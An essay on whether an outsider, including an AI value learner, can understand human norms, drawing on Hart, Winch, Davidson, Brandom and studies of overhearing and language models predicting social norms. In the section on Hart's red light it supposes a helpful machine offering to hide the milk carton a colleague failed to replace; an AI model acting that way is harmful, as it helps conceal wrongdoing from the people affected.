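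In *Mindshaping*, a set of abstracts for a 2026 symposium, Apperly and Fernández Castro both draw on Zawidzki's ideas. Apperly presents what appear to be the same data, with the sample rounded to 2,500, and concludes that people's abilities vary because "we are not shaped equally". Fernández Castro is more concerned with who sets the standards. In his view, calling someone a student or a spouse, or saying that she believes something, invokes norms about how she should behave from then on, and the people those norms apply to can dispute them. He reads the neurodiversity movement as such a dispute. A learner that treated the majority's interpretation of autistic people as correct would therefore be taking a side in that dispute.

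The finding about resemblance supports Zawidzki's claim that likeness makes people easier to understand. But it is a correlation from a single culture, so it cannot show how far flexibility would help someone understand people in an unfamiliar culture. The study also did not measure the effect of taking part. Participants read stories by people they had never met, and many still understood what the writers had in mind. This counts against the claim that a mindreader must be engaged with the very people she is trying to understand. It leaves open whether she must once have been engaged with somebody, because all 2,612 participants had grown up among people who talked to them and corrected them.

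Testing a prediction by Apperly and his co-authors would help to decide this. They expect children who hear and join in a lot of rich conversation to become better at thinking of plausible interpretations. They expect exchanging reasons, where children have to explain themselves and others, to particularly improve children's ability to choose the right interpretation. If children who mostly listened chose just as well, even the weaker premise would have little support.

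## Can an outsider grasp norms and values without accepting them?

The readers in Lee's study understood strangers, but they all belonged to some community and accepted some of its norms. Philosophers have approached the outsider's problem by asking what understanding a norm requires. If it required accepting the norm, a learner outside human practices could never understand their norms, however much it observed. The dispute developed over whether an anthropologist who thinks witchcraft is an illusion can understand people who organise their lives around it, and whether a lawyer can describe a legal system without endorsing it.

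Adopting a point of view is different from accepting it. Someone adopts a point of view by working out what follows from it, including what counts as a reason and what would be a mistake. She accepts it if she also lets it guide her own conduct and judges other people by it. A barrister, for example, adopts her client's point of view in court and may drop it when she leaves. Several arguments that seem to show that an outsider must accept a point of view to grasp it show only that she must adopt it.

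### Hart's red light

In the chapter "Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules" of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a man watching a traffic signal on a busy street. The man says only that when the light turns red, the traffic will probably stop. He treats the light as a natural sign, as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a signal to stop and therefore as a reason for stopping. By recording what happens to drivers who don't stop, he may also learn to predict the shouting and the fines. Hart grants that the man could become good at this, and could even live among the drivers without getting into trouble, but he still cannot describe them as following a rule.

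Hart argues that an observer who predicts punishment well can still miss what an obligation is, because people can have an obligation without being likely to suffer, or be likely to suffer without having an obligation. A gunman's victim is obliged to hand over his money, but nobody would say he had an obligation to. A man who has bribed the court still has an obligation to report for military service, although there is no chance that anyone will punish him. If "obligation" meant "likelihood of punishment", that last sentence would contradict itself, and it plainly doesn't. People who accept a rule treat a breach as a reason for hostility, as well as grounds for predicting it.

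The difference matters for a machine that acts on what it learns. Suppose that in Ana's office whoever finishes the milk buys more, and that a colleague finishes it late on Friday and doesn't replace it, when nobody will find out. A machine that had learned only which acts bring reproach would not classify this as wrong, and if it was designed to be helpful it might offer to hide the carton. With more data it could learn to predict what people would say if they did find out, but it would still have no way to represent the colleague as having done something he shouldn't.

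Hart describes an observer who does not accept a group's rules but reports that its members do, and how they see those rules. This observer can still speak of rules and obligations. Legal theorists, including Hart, generally write from this position.

He also points out that in any society some people reject the rules and care about them only as signs of possible punishment. These people drive and pay taxes like everybody else, yet they see the rules much as the traffic watcher does. So taking part does not guarantee an insider's understanding either. A machine that acts among people and is trained with penalties could end up in the same position.

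### Winch and the poison oracle

Peter Winch argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that anyone who studies a society has to understand it through that society's own rules. Every science has to decide when two events are of the same kind. Physicists can decide this by the standards of physics, but the people in a society have their own standards for what counts as doing the same thing, and Winch thought anyone studying them must use those standards. In the Gospel of Luke, a Pharisee thanks God that he is better than other men, and a tax collector asks for mercy. Whether both men are praying depends on what prayer is, which is a religious question that counting words or gestures could not answer. Winch inferred that a historian of religion must have some religious feeling.

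This requirement is weaker than it may seem, since a historian can have some religious feeling and still reject the religion she studies. Winch also allowed scholars to use terms that the participants never use, such as economists' "liquidity preference", as long as those terms connect with ideas the participants have.

Winch developed the view in a 1964 essay about the Azande of central Africa, using fieldwork by the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard. When the Azande want to know whether a witch is harming them, they give poison to a chicken, ask the question, and take the answer from whether the bird dies. They also believe that witchcraft passes from parent to child. It seems to follow that if one man is a witch, so are all the men of his clan, but the Azande do not draw that conclusion. Evans-Pritchard thought they failed to see a contradiction because they took no theoretical interest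 in the subject. Winch replied that a European who presses the point has misunderstood what the beliefs are for. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog, in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, summarise his position by saying that belief in witchcraft is one of many human ways of coping with conflict and misfortune, not a primitive substitute for science. On this view, reasoning from the inside includes knowing which inferences the insiders would not make. A machine that drew every logical consequence of what people told it would often get this wrong.

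Evans-Pritchard's conduct among the Azande is hard to reconcile with the view that understanding a practice requires accepting it. He kept a supply of the oracle's poison, ran his household by its answers, and reported that this worked as well as any other method he knew, yet he never came to believe in witches. Winch thought Evans-Pritchard had misjudged the Azande in some respects, but took nearly everything he knew about them from Evans-Pritchard's book. If a philosopher in Britain could use an unbelieving anthropologist's book to correct him, then understanding the practice required neither belief in witches nor a stay among the Azande.

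Winch expected that studying another way of life would change the person studying it. *Seriously to study another way of life*, a chapter on his work, says that such study necessarily means trying to extend one's own way of life, not simply fitting the other within its existing boundaries. This is a smaller change than conversion. In *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*, Pettit (2000) finds Winch persuasive about how to understand individuals but thinks that only some of what he says about whole societies is sound. The claim that matters for a value learner is the one about individuals. If the machine counts the slices of cake Ana eats, it is using its own category. Ana and her friends count lapses, and a slice she eats out of politeness at a funeral may not be one.

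### What Davidson's interpreter brings along

Winch warned against judging people by foreign standards, but Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter must start from his own standards. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker whose language and beliefs were unknown.

The interpreter begins by noticing which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. He can often tell that someone sincerely accepts a sentence before he knows what it means. Suppose Kurt and others in his community accept "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby and reject it when it is dry. The interpreter assumes that they are mostly right about the weather, and infers that "Es regnet" is true when it is raining. He continues in this way until he has a theory of the whole language, choosing the theory on which speakers are right as often as is plausible and make only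 mistakes he can explain.

Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Without it, the interpreter would have the same trouble as an observer who tries to split Ana's policy into a planner and a reward. What Kurt says depends on both what he believes and what his words mean, so any meaning fits if the interpreter can attribute strange enough beliefs to him. Charity limits those beliefs enough for the interpreter to work out the meanings. It is therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Davidson thought it was unavoidable, because an interpreter who found a creature's beliefs mostly false and inconsistent would have no reason to think the creature had any beliefs.

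More evidence does not remove an interpreter's need for charity. Davidson restricted his interpreter to behaviour, as Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. In a 1974 reply to Davidson, David Lewis allowed the interpreter every physical fact about a man named Karl, including facts about his brain, and asked how to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts. Lewis still needed charity, and he extended it to desires. The interpreter should represent Karl as wanting what he ought to want, which in practice means roughly what the interpreter would have wanted in Karl's place.

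This settles the question of Ana's cake too easily. An interpreter who cares strongly about health will see the slice as a lapse, and one who thinks life is too short for diets will conclude that she now knows better. Both would be reading Ana charitably. Davidson's interpreter is an outsider to Kurt's community, but he has his own beliefs and standards, and everything he finds out depends on them. A machine would also need beliefs and standards, and its interpretation of Ana would depend on which ones it had.

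### Predicting the next use of "cruel"

John McDowell's *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) is often cited as showing that outsiders cannot master a community's value words. The paper attacks the idea that such a word has two separable parts, a neutral description and an attitude. On this view, "cruel" picks out acts with certain factual features, and its users disapprove of those acts. An observer could then learn the factual part, ignore the disapproval, and still predict what people would call cruel next.

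McDowell doubted that one can always separate out the factual part of a word's meaning. People may call a beating, a practical joke, a remark about someone's dead father, or a long silence "cruel", but not a surgeon who causes far more pain than any of these. The cruel acts may have nothing in common when described neutrally. Only a concern shared by users of the word groups them together, so someone with no inkling of that concern would not know how to apply the word to new cases. McDowell drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had argued that no list of past examples dictates by itself how to continue even a series as simple as 2, 4, 6.

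However, the outsider in this argument does not even try to make sense of people's admiration or disapproval. McDowell doubts that such an outsider could predict how people will use a word, but he says explicitly that predicting this need not be difficult for someone who simply doesn't share their attitude.

Bernard Williams held nearly the same view in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), although he can be quoted in support of the outsider. He called concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage "thick" because the facts determine when they apply, and applying them usually gives someone a reason to act. He described an observer, much like a good anthropologist, who learns to predict how a community will use such a concept without sharing its values. To do this, the observer has to grasp in imagination what the concept is for, rather than treat it as an odd way of sorting neutral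 facts. An atheist can often tell which jokes a believer will find blasphemous, provided she has some idea of what holiness means to him.

Williams thought the observer's real limitation was in what he could say on his own account. An atheist, for example, won't herself call a joke blasphemous, except in inverted commas. Williams compared this with school slang that only pupils may use, though outsiders can fully understand it and know when a pupil has used it correctly.

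McDowell's argument has a gap when applied to machines. He gives reasons to think that no one could state a neutral definition of "cruel". But a statistical learner doesn't need a definition, so it might still predict how people use the word without grasping the concern behind it. A defender of McDowell can reply that such a learner will fail on cases unlike its examples, or that it has grasped the concern in some form. This is partly a question of fact, and researchers have run experiments on it with people who learned how a group talks without taking part in its practice.

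### Must an interpreter judge the reasons?

Jürgen Habermas asks for more than imagination. He holds that nobody can understand a reason without taking a position on whether it is good.

Habermas's argument starts from three kinds of claim that people make when they speak, usually without spelling them out. According to *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1984, first published in German in 1981), a speaker claims that what she says is true, that it is right or appropriate under shared norms, and that she means it. When a colleague offers cake and Ana says "No thanks, I promised I'd stay off sweets," she implies that she did promise, that such a promise is an appropriate reason to refuse, and that she isn't just waiting for him to insist. He could dispute any of these claims, and she could defend it with reasons.

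According to Habermas, an interpreter can understand what Ana said only by knowing what would make it acceptable, and so what reasons she could give. The interpreter cannot record these reasons as he would a height or a colour. To see "I promised" as a reason for refusing is to see how it supports refusing, and whoever sees that has already begun to judge whether it does. The interpreter must therefore respond with a yes or a no, or deliberately suspend judgement. Habermas calls this position virtual participation (*The Problem of Meaning Interpretation in Social Sciences*, 2008). The interpreter weighs reasons as the people in the conversation do, but has no aims of his own in it.

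The argument moves too quickly from seeing what a reason is meant to support to judging whether it is a good one. A historian can understand why a medieval doctor bled a patient if he thought an excess of blood had caused the fever. She sees that the treatment makes sense if the premise is true, and she can explain this to her students without judging the premise. But if the doctor had written that he bled the patient because it was Tuesday, she would notice that the day of the week does not support the treatment, and would look for a missing belief, perhaps about the planets. So an interpreter has to judge whether a reason supports an action, even if she doesn't have to judge whether the premises are true. This is weaker than what Habermas claims, but it still means that she can't merely record events.

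A learner that stored "because I promised" and "because it's Tuesday" only as phrases that precede refusals would miss how they differ. If Ana refuses because of a promise to her friends, they can release her from it and remove her reason for refusing, but they can't change the fact that it's Tuesday. To know this in advance, the learner has to understand how promises work as reasons. It doesn't have to think Ana's promise was wise or talk to her.

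### The meat-eater's advice

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives the clearest example of adopting a point of view without accepting it. At a dinner party, he tells a vegetarian friend, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." Raz eats meat and sees nothing wrong with the dish, but he is speaking from a vegetarian's point of view, and his friend knows it. In another of his examples, an orthodox Jew who knows little of his religion's law asks a Catholic expert in Rabbinical law what he should do, and the Catholic tells him. Raz calls such remarks detached statements.

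It is hard to say what they mean. The speaker uses the word "should" but does not think that his friend has any reason to refuse the dish. McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, considers the obvious suggestion, that the remark is short for "If you intend to live as a vegetarian, you ought not to eat this." Write *I* for the intention, *A* for leaving the dish alone, and O for "you ought". The suggestion is then

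*I* → O(*A*)

The trouble is that if the friend does have the intention, it follows that he really ought to leave the dish. People could then create obligations merely by intending things. By the same pattern, someone who intended to be a serial killer ought to murder several people. McBride therefore puts the whole conditional under the "ought":

O(*I* → *A*)

This requires the friend not to combine the intention with eating the dish. He can comply by leaving the dish or by giving up vegetarianism, and nothing follows about which he ought to do. The would-be killer can comply by dropping the intention, and the norm against murder requires him to do so.

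The analysis fits a machine that reminds Ana of her vow. If the machine said "You shouldn't have that," it would be pointing out that eating the slice of cake conflicts with her vow, without telling her which to give up. As McGeer allows, she could decline the cake or take back the vow.

Noah Landay, in a 2023 thesis that draws on Wittgenstein, argues that Raz's account of these examples fails and that the problem it was meant to solve rests on a conceptual error. Whichever theory is right, people do give advice of this kind, and their friends find it useful. A visiting lawyer can say "It is the law that..." about a system she despises, so a speaker's vocabulary does not show whether she accepts the norms she is applying. This complicates Hart's view, in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a later chapter of his book, that these words are the natural expression of people who accept the rules.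 Likewise, a chatbot that tells someone what they ought to do may not accept the norms it is applying.

Detached advice also takes more skill than the dinner party example suggests. Its truth depends on what the point of view requires, and McBride allows that finding this out may take difficult interpretation, which may sometimes include moral judgement. It is easy to advise a vegetarian friend about a stew with meat in it, but for oysters, or meat grown from cells in a laboratory, the adviser has to know why his friend is a vegetarian. Laboratory meat may be fine if the reason is animal suffering, but may not be if the reason is religious. An adviser on rabbinical law can consult texts and experts, but there are none for Ana's vow, and if nobody has considered whether honey counts as a sweet, there may be no answer to find.

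### Brandom's two sets of books

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) seems to leave no room for an outside interpreter. In Brandom's account, a person who asserts something commits to defending it and licenses others to rely on it. People who talk to one another therefore keep a kind of score of each other's commitments and entitlements. When Ana says that she has given up sweets, a colleague notes that she is committed to refusing cake, that ordering a pudding would conflict with what she said, and that she is no longer entitled to complain if he doesn't save her a slice. Like defenders of the regulative view, Brandom thinks that talk of what people believe and intend belongs to this practice of holding them to their commitments.

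In *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, a reply to Habermas, Brandom (2000) says that people keep score on one another in two sorts of books. One records what a speaker takes herself to be committed to, and the other records what she has actually committed herself to, as far as the scorekeeper can judge. Suppose Ana has vowed to avoid added sugar and believes that a fruit yoghurt contains none, but her colleague has read the label and knows that it does. In his first book, eating the yoghurt is consistent with her vow, while in his second it breaks the vow.

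He can't fill in that other book without views of his own. He has to decide what the label means and whether a sugary yoghurt is a sweet, and in doing so he takes on commitments that others could dispute. Brandom concludes that someone who interprets a community as bound by norms is doing what its members do when they interpret one another, and is therefore in the position of a participant.

Brandom's interpreter is a very quiet participant, though. Habermas complained that the interpreter resembles a public assessing what a speaker says, when he should resemble someone the speaker addresses and expects an answer from. In Brandom's account, Habermas said, each round of talk opens with an ascription from a third-person perspective. Brandom replied that this was "on the whole a fair characterization". He pointed out that people in his account can challenge one another's claims, and that anyone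 who attributes commitments also undertakes them. But he conceded that he had given no role to face-to-face exchanges in which two people reach an understanding and both know it.

So the collapse requires an observer to keep books on a practice, but not to join it. Someone could sit in Ana's office for a year and keep both sets of books without speaking. Similarly, an accountant has to judge which debts to a firm are likely to be repaid, even though none of the money is owed to her.

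Bookkeeping would give a value learner a way to separate some errors from values, which inverse reinforcement learning lacks. If Ana eats the yoghurt, the difference between the two books shows that she is wrong about sugar but still committed to her vow, so a helpful machine should tell her about the label. The cake is harder, because she knows what is in it. Both books record a broken commitment, and neither shows whether she still wants to stop. A scorekeeper would ordinarily leave the vow standing until she took it back. That default is sensible and much more specific than an instruction to be charitable, but it is another normative assumption, and it can be wrong because people do drop resolutions without telling anybody.

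The silent bookkeeper's own mistakes are also hard to catch. Brandom says people improve their grasp of the concepts that bind them by running into conflicts among their own commitments, often when they act on them. A bookkeeper who never acts on an entry will run into fewer conflicts, and Ana cannot object to an entry she has never seen. That is a good reason to show her the books, but it concerns their accuracy. A bookkeeper can understand what a commitment is and still get some entries wrong.

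### Where acceptance is needed

None of these arguments shows that an outsider must accept a community's norms to understand them. Hart, McDowell and Williams explicitly say he need not, Raz's dinner guest understands a norm without accepting it, and Habermas's interpreter may reject the claims he interprets. But together the arguments make a good case against a learner that treats people's words and actions purely as events to predict. The machine's model has to represent Ana's reasons as reasons, so that the machine can work out what would follow if one of them no longer applied.

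An interpreter also needs standards of his own about what is true and what supports what, according to Davidson, Brandom and what survives of Habermas's argument. He does not have to take them from the people he is interpreting, but he could not begin without any. A machine must get these standards from its designers or its training, and they will affect its account of everyone it studies.

The outsiders' case also has a weakness, because all of its successful outsiders are insiders somewhere else. The Catholic expert knows from his own church what it is like to live under religious law, and Evans-Pritchard came from a country with many ways of coping with misfortune. These examples show that people can use what they know from a practice they accept to understand the norms of one they don't, but not that something which had never accepted any norm could understand them. The participants'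 arguments don't rule this out either, since none of those philosophers was describing such a creature.

These points do not refute the constitutive claim either. If Ana and her friends have never decided whether her vow rules out honey, an outsider can work out which answers would fit her reasons for the vow, but this does not commit Ana to any of them.

Understanding a norm also doesn't determine how someone will use that understanding. A swindler may understand promises as well as an honest man does, and use that understanding to exploit people who keep theirs. A value learner has to act on what it learns, so its designers must get it to accept at least the norm that Ana's values count as reasons for what it does. It can accept that norm without sharing any of her values, as Raz does when he warns his friend about the meat.

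## How much can be learned by listening in on other people's talk?

A value learner can hear a great deal without ever speaking. Ana made her vow aloud, and her friends reproached her aloud when she broke it. McGeer and Brandom think people understand one another through such promises, rebukes and excuses, and anyone within earshot can hear them. So someone who thinks observation is enough can accept most of what these philosophers say about commitments. The learner only has to observe the practice itself by listening as people make commitments and hold one another to them, as the silent bookkeeper in Ana's office would.

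Talk is still behaviour, so the learner needs a normative assumption to infer values from it, for instance that people usually mean their vows. Even with that assumption, the learner is only overhearing, and may understand less than the people talking. Psychologists have been testing this since the 1980s. Newer evidence comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn mostly from text that people wrote for one another.

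### Hearing every word

Michael Schober and Herbert Clark ran the best-known experiment on overhearing in 1989. One person, the director, had a row of cards showing odd figures and described them so that a partner, the matcher, could put her own cards in the same order. The two could talk as much as they liked. Overhearers, who could hear every word but not speak, tried to arrange the cards too. The matchers placed nearly all the cards correctly, according to a summary by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*. The overhearers got about 80 per cent right in the first round and about 90 per cent by the fourth. People who began listening only at the third round did worst, at 68 to 73 per cent, even though they could stop and restart the recording.

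The likely reason is that speakers stop explaining once their addressee has understood. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argue that people talking to each other try to establish that the addressee has grasped what the speaker meant "well enough for current purposes". The director offers a description, the matcher says she is lost or suggests another, and they go on until she has the card. An overhearer may find the card long before then, or may still be searching when they move on. She can't ask them to wait, and nobody checks whether she follows. Speakers adjust what they say when an addressee is distracted, as *Remembering conversation in group settings* (2024) points out, but they make no such allowance for an overhearer.

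Listening in is even harder for someone who starts late, because partners invent shorthand. In experiments by Rogers, Fay and Maybery (*Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion*, 2013), different people called the same shape an "ice skater", a "ballerina", a "T man" and a "piranha fish". Once a pair has agreed on "piranha fish", they don't need to explain it again. In the conversations Wang and colleagues studied, the number of words fell by about half between the first round and the second.

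Ana's friends might do the same. On the evening of her vow, one of them asks whether it covers birthdays, and they agree that she may have one slice at somebody else's birthday but no seconds. A month later a colleague offers her more of his birthday cake, and she says "birthday rules". A learner that heard the first conversation knows she is keeping her vow, but one that started listening last week might think she means that she can eat as much as she likes on birthdays.

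These results support learning by observation more than they first appear to. A shape in the game is a piranha fish only because two players have agreed to call it one, yet the overhearers found out most of what the players had settled between themselves. They missed the rest for lack of evidence, which the director could have supplied by talking a little longer. The game is easier than learning values in one respect, though, because there is always a correct card.

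Wang and colleagues tested seven models that can process both text and images as overhearers. The models received the pictures and transcripts of recorded conversations between ten pairs of students, who had matched pictures of dogs and baskets without error. The best average score in any round was 76.5 per cent, and the models did not improve consistently as they read more of a pair's conversations. Giving two of the models the correct answers after each round made no significant difference. Those two usually did much better when given one description at a time, which suggests that they were losing track of the conversation more than misreading the pictures. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and no human overhearers attempted the same task, so the scores are a poor guide to what a model could learn by listening now.

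### Reading the transcript afterwards

The outsiders in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) had less information than Schober and Clark's overhearers. They read transcripts of other people's online matching games, usually one exchange at a time and in random order, and for each exchange had to pick the right picture out of twelve. In an experiment with descriptions from the first and last rounds of 40 games, they were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 8.3 per cent expected from guessing, though the original players did better.

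Outsiders could do this because the players' labels were rarely arbitrary. A pair that calls a shape "ice skater" has noticed a resemblance that a stranger can usually notice too. The outsiders did best on descriptions that resembled other groups' descriptions, and their accuracy depended more on the picture than on the reader. Boyce and colleagues also cite an older experiment in which pairs tried to hide their meaning from an overhearer, who could often work it out anyway.

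A further experiment separated two advantages the players had, which were seeing the conversation in order and taking part in it. The researchers picked ten games in which the players had developed especially private labels. Each new participant read all the exchanges from one game, 99 of them in the original order and 97 in a scrambled order. Reading in order multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.24, and having been a player multiplied them by a further 4.35. For someone with an even chance of picking the right picture, the first advantage would raise that chance to 69 per cent, and both together would raise it to 91 per cent. The benefit of reading in order shrank in later rounds, but the benefit of having played did not.

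This is the best evidence here that taking part adds something to listening, but Boyce and colleagues warn that the players may simply have tried harder or spent more time. The comparison may also overstate how well outsiders learn, because the screen told them after every answer whether they were right. Somebody listening to Ana's friends gets no such help, so a learner that misunderstands "birthday rules" may go on misunderstanding it for months.

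How much an overhearer misses also depends on who is talking. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier study in which overhearers understood the outcome of a ten-person discussion better than that of a five-person one. They suggest that larger groups have more points of view to reconcile, so a listener hears the subject described in more ways. A value learner might therefore learn more from an office meeting about how to share chores than from a conversation between two old friends who settled the matter years ago.

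### Passing for an insider

Card games are very different from a trade or a way of life. The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and by the end of the 1990s he was having technical arguments with them. In 2000 he told Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, that the physicists had not learned enough about noise from a 40-metre prototype to justify building detectors four kilometres long. Barish answered him with figures. Collins could not have built either machine, and he called his ability to talk physics without doing it "interactional expertise".

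Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, trace the idea partly to Winch. A community's language grows out of what its members do, so no group could have developed the language of physics by conversation alone. But they think one person can understand a practice through its language without taking part in the rest of it. Their example is a lion cub that can talk. A language made by lions would have no word for chairs, because lions have no use for them. A cub raised among people could still learn what a chair is from their talk, even though its legs are the wrong shape for sitting on one.

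The boldest version of their claim is that someone who has only the language can become as fluent as a practitioner, so that no test using language alone could tell the two apart. They test this with the imitation game, an adaptation of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to some group sends written questions to two hidden people, one who also belongs to the group and one who is pretending to.

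The first games, which began in 2004, were about colour blindness and perfect pitch. Colour-blind people could pass as having normal colour vision, since they had spent their lives among people who talk about colours. People without perfect pitch, most of whom had spent little time with anyone who has it, could not pass as having it. Collins and Evans then tried blind people, expecting the hypothesis to fail there, and were "genuinely surprised" when it held. Blind people imitated sighted people better than sighted people imitated blind people, probably because blind people hear sighted people talk every day, while most sighted people seldom talk to blind people.

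Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) repeated the blindness test under tighter control in *The Modified Imitation Game*. In the original game, judges wrote their own questions, which varied in difficulty, and some people played more than one role, so what they learned in one could help them in another. In the new version, blind and sighted people did the same task. They described their thoughts as they crossed a street, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Other blind people, sighted people with little experience of blindness, and sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around then judged the transcripts one by one. The researchers concluded that people can pick up a group's unspoken knowledge by immersing themselves in the group.

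If a blind person can learn from talk what it is like to judge traffic by eye, as the imitation games suggest, a machine might learn what temptation is like without ever being tempted. But the games do not show that listening is enough, because the blind participants had been talking to sighted people all their lives. They had asked what things looked like, said things that made no sense to a sighted person, and heard why. Collins had learned physics in the same way, by saying things to physicists who told him he was wrong. Collins and Evans insist that by "language" they mean something people do together, not only words and grammar. So their subjects had reached at least the third grade of participation, asking questions. Testing the second grade would require people who had listened to a group for years without ever speaking to its members, and such people are rare.

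Collins and Evans add that talk gives people an understanding of a practice but not the ability to carry it out. They also suspect that a speaker's language will decay or become distorted if the speaker loses touch with practitioners. If so, a machine that learned from people's talk up to a certain date would gradually get worse at understanding them unless it kept listening.

### What physicists don't write down

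Language models learn from an enormous amount of talk, but nearly all of it is written. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that the models therefore miss the conversations in which experts form their judgements. Their main example is a survey in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One of them said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but none of them planned to follow it up.

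Their reasons had little to do with the equations. They had never heard of the author or the journal, which seemed to consist largely of the same few people citing one another, and something about the style was wrong. The paper looked like one more attack on relativity, and physicists had long since stopped taking those seriously. Collins and Thorne think scientists acquire this kind of judgement mostly by talking to colleagues in small, closed groups, which language models are not part of.

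A group may also know things that its members don't talk about, at least at first. Early builders of one kind of laser who worked from circuit diagrams stood a capacitor on the bench because it was heavy, and its long lead kept the laser from working. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the laser, and theirs could work. The importance of the lead's length became widely known only later. A visitor who watched carefully and never spoke might therefore have succeeded where a learner with only the diagrams would have failed.

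The argument is stronger on what models have access to than on what they can work out. Most of the physicists' reasons leave traces in writing. For example, a model can find out that nobody cites a journal. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might happen to find similar criteria in written sources. They reply that such statistics would also exclude every radical new idea, whereas physicists know that they might be ignoring "an unknown Einstein" and sometimes consider a wild idea. But the physicists in the survey also relied largely on reputation, so the difference is probably one of degree. Collins and Thorne also accept that a machine able to handle speech could in principle join a group of physicists and learn from it. They think it would still need something like a physicist's general training first, as Collins would.

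People work out many of their values in conversations that nobody writes down. If Ana's friends decide over dinner that honey doesn't count as a sweet, that decision will not appear in any text. But models do well where opinion has already settled in writing. When Collins and Thorne asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, every answer was no. Models should do well on widely shared social norms for the same reason.

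### Is it all right to read in church?

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour, such as singing, flirting and eating, with 15 settings, such as a bus, a job interview and a church, to make 555 scenarios. A group of 555 Americans (the matching number is a coincidence) each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average American rating for every scenario.

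GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the averages (R² = 0.89) and were typically off by 0.68 points. All 555 people were further off. When the researchers rounded the model's answers to whole numbers, as people's answers had to be, two people came closer than it did. Three models from later in 2025 also came closer to the averages than at least 96 per cent of the participants. One of them, GPT-5, ranked the scenarios slightly better than GPT-4.5, but its estimates were further from the averages.

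GPT-4.5's largest errors included these:

| Scenario | Average human rating | GPT-4.5's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| Reading in church | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Running at a football game | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.0 | 1.3 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture when they rated reading in church, while the model treated reading as a private activity that ignores the service. The model may also have missed that mumbling, which sounds rude in general, is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. Films and novels may have made kissing at the movies seem more acceptable than other people in the cinema find it. These explanations are guesses, but they are what one would expect from a learner that knows such places mainly from text. Such a learner is in much the same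 position as the overhearer in *Do You Know What I Know?*, a study of how children communicate. She sat with her back to the players and could hear them without seeing which shape they were discussing.

The later models tended to err in the same direction. The correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so the mistakes are not limited to one company's product.

### Did the models really beat people?

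The comparison is not quite fair, as Strimling and colleagues acknowledge, because the models estimated an average while the people gave their own ratings. Suppose half of a group rates eating on a bus at 9 and the other half at 5. The average is 7, so a model that estimates 7 is exactly right, while everybody in the group is two points off. The researchers reply that people who rate how appropriate something is are reporting what they think the shared norm is, not their own taste. This is plausible for belching at a job interview but less so for praying aloud on a bus, because many people have their own views about whether that should be acceptable.

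A 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removes most of this difficulty. It used the same 555 scenarios but asked 320 people to estimate the population's average, as the models had to. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, treating a behaviour as simply right or wrong, even though the question was about what others thought.

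The follow-up also found that different people err in different directions, so combining their estimates cancels much of the error. Combining several models' estimates helps very little, because the models make similar errors. Estimates that combined people and models were substantially better than those from either alone. A designer who wants to catch a model's errors about church should therefore ask some people rather than a second model, which will probably make the same errors. Asking questions takes the learner a small step beyond listening in.

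### Norms that nobody explains to strangers

All 555 scenarios concern widely shared American norms. A model that predicts them well may not be able to predict the norms of a less familiar country, or of a group whose views differ from the majority's. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) compared 11 models with 100 people who had judged social rules of thumb, and the models' answers were closer to those of younger people and people with higher incomes. An average also reveals little about any one person. A model may correctly predict that most Americans think it polite to offer a colleague cake, but not whether Ana would like people to stop offering it to her.

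The overhearing experiments suggest why models might do well on public norms and less well on private ones. Rogers and colleagues describe work by Fussell and Krauss in which people wrote descriptions of shapes, either for themselves or for somebody else. Strangers understood the descriptions better when they were written for somebody else, and descriptions written for a friend worked better for that friend than for a stranger. Much of what people publish is for strangers. An etiquette column explains how to behave at a funeral because its readers may not know, and a novelist has to make clear why a remark was cruel. A model that learns from such writing is hardly an overhearer, because the writer assumed readers with roughly the background knowledge the model has. Ana's friends are not writing for outsiders, so a model that read their messages would be much closer to Schober and Clark's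 late overhearer. Nobody has tested models on the norms of such a small group in the way Strimling and colleagues tested them on the norms of a country.

Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, distinguish recognising that something is inappropriate from anticipating who will enforce the norm and how. Ana's friends may all agree that she shouldn't have eaten the slice, but perhaps only the oldest is allowed to tease her about it. A rating from 0 to 9 doesn't capture this, and a learner that got it wrong could do harm by reproaching her itself.

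### Were the models only listening?

Strimling and colleagues take their results to show that a system can learn social norms from language alone. However, the models they tested had not learned from text alone. Developers had first trained them to predict text, and then trained them further on human judgements of their answers. Collins and Thorne stress this second stage, in which people correct the models directly and can pass on things they have only ever said aloud.

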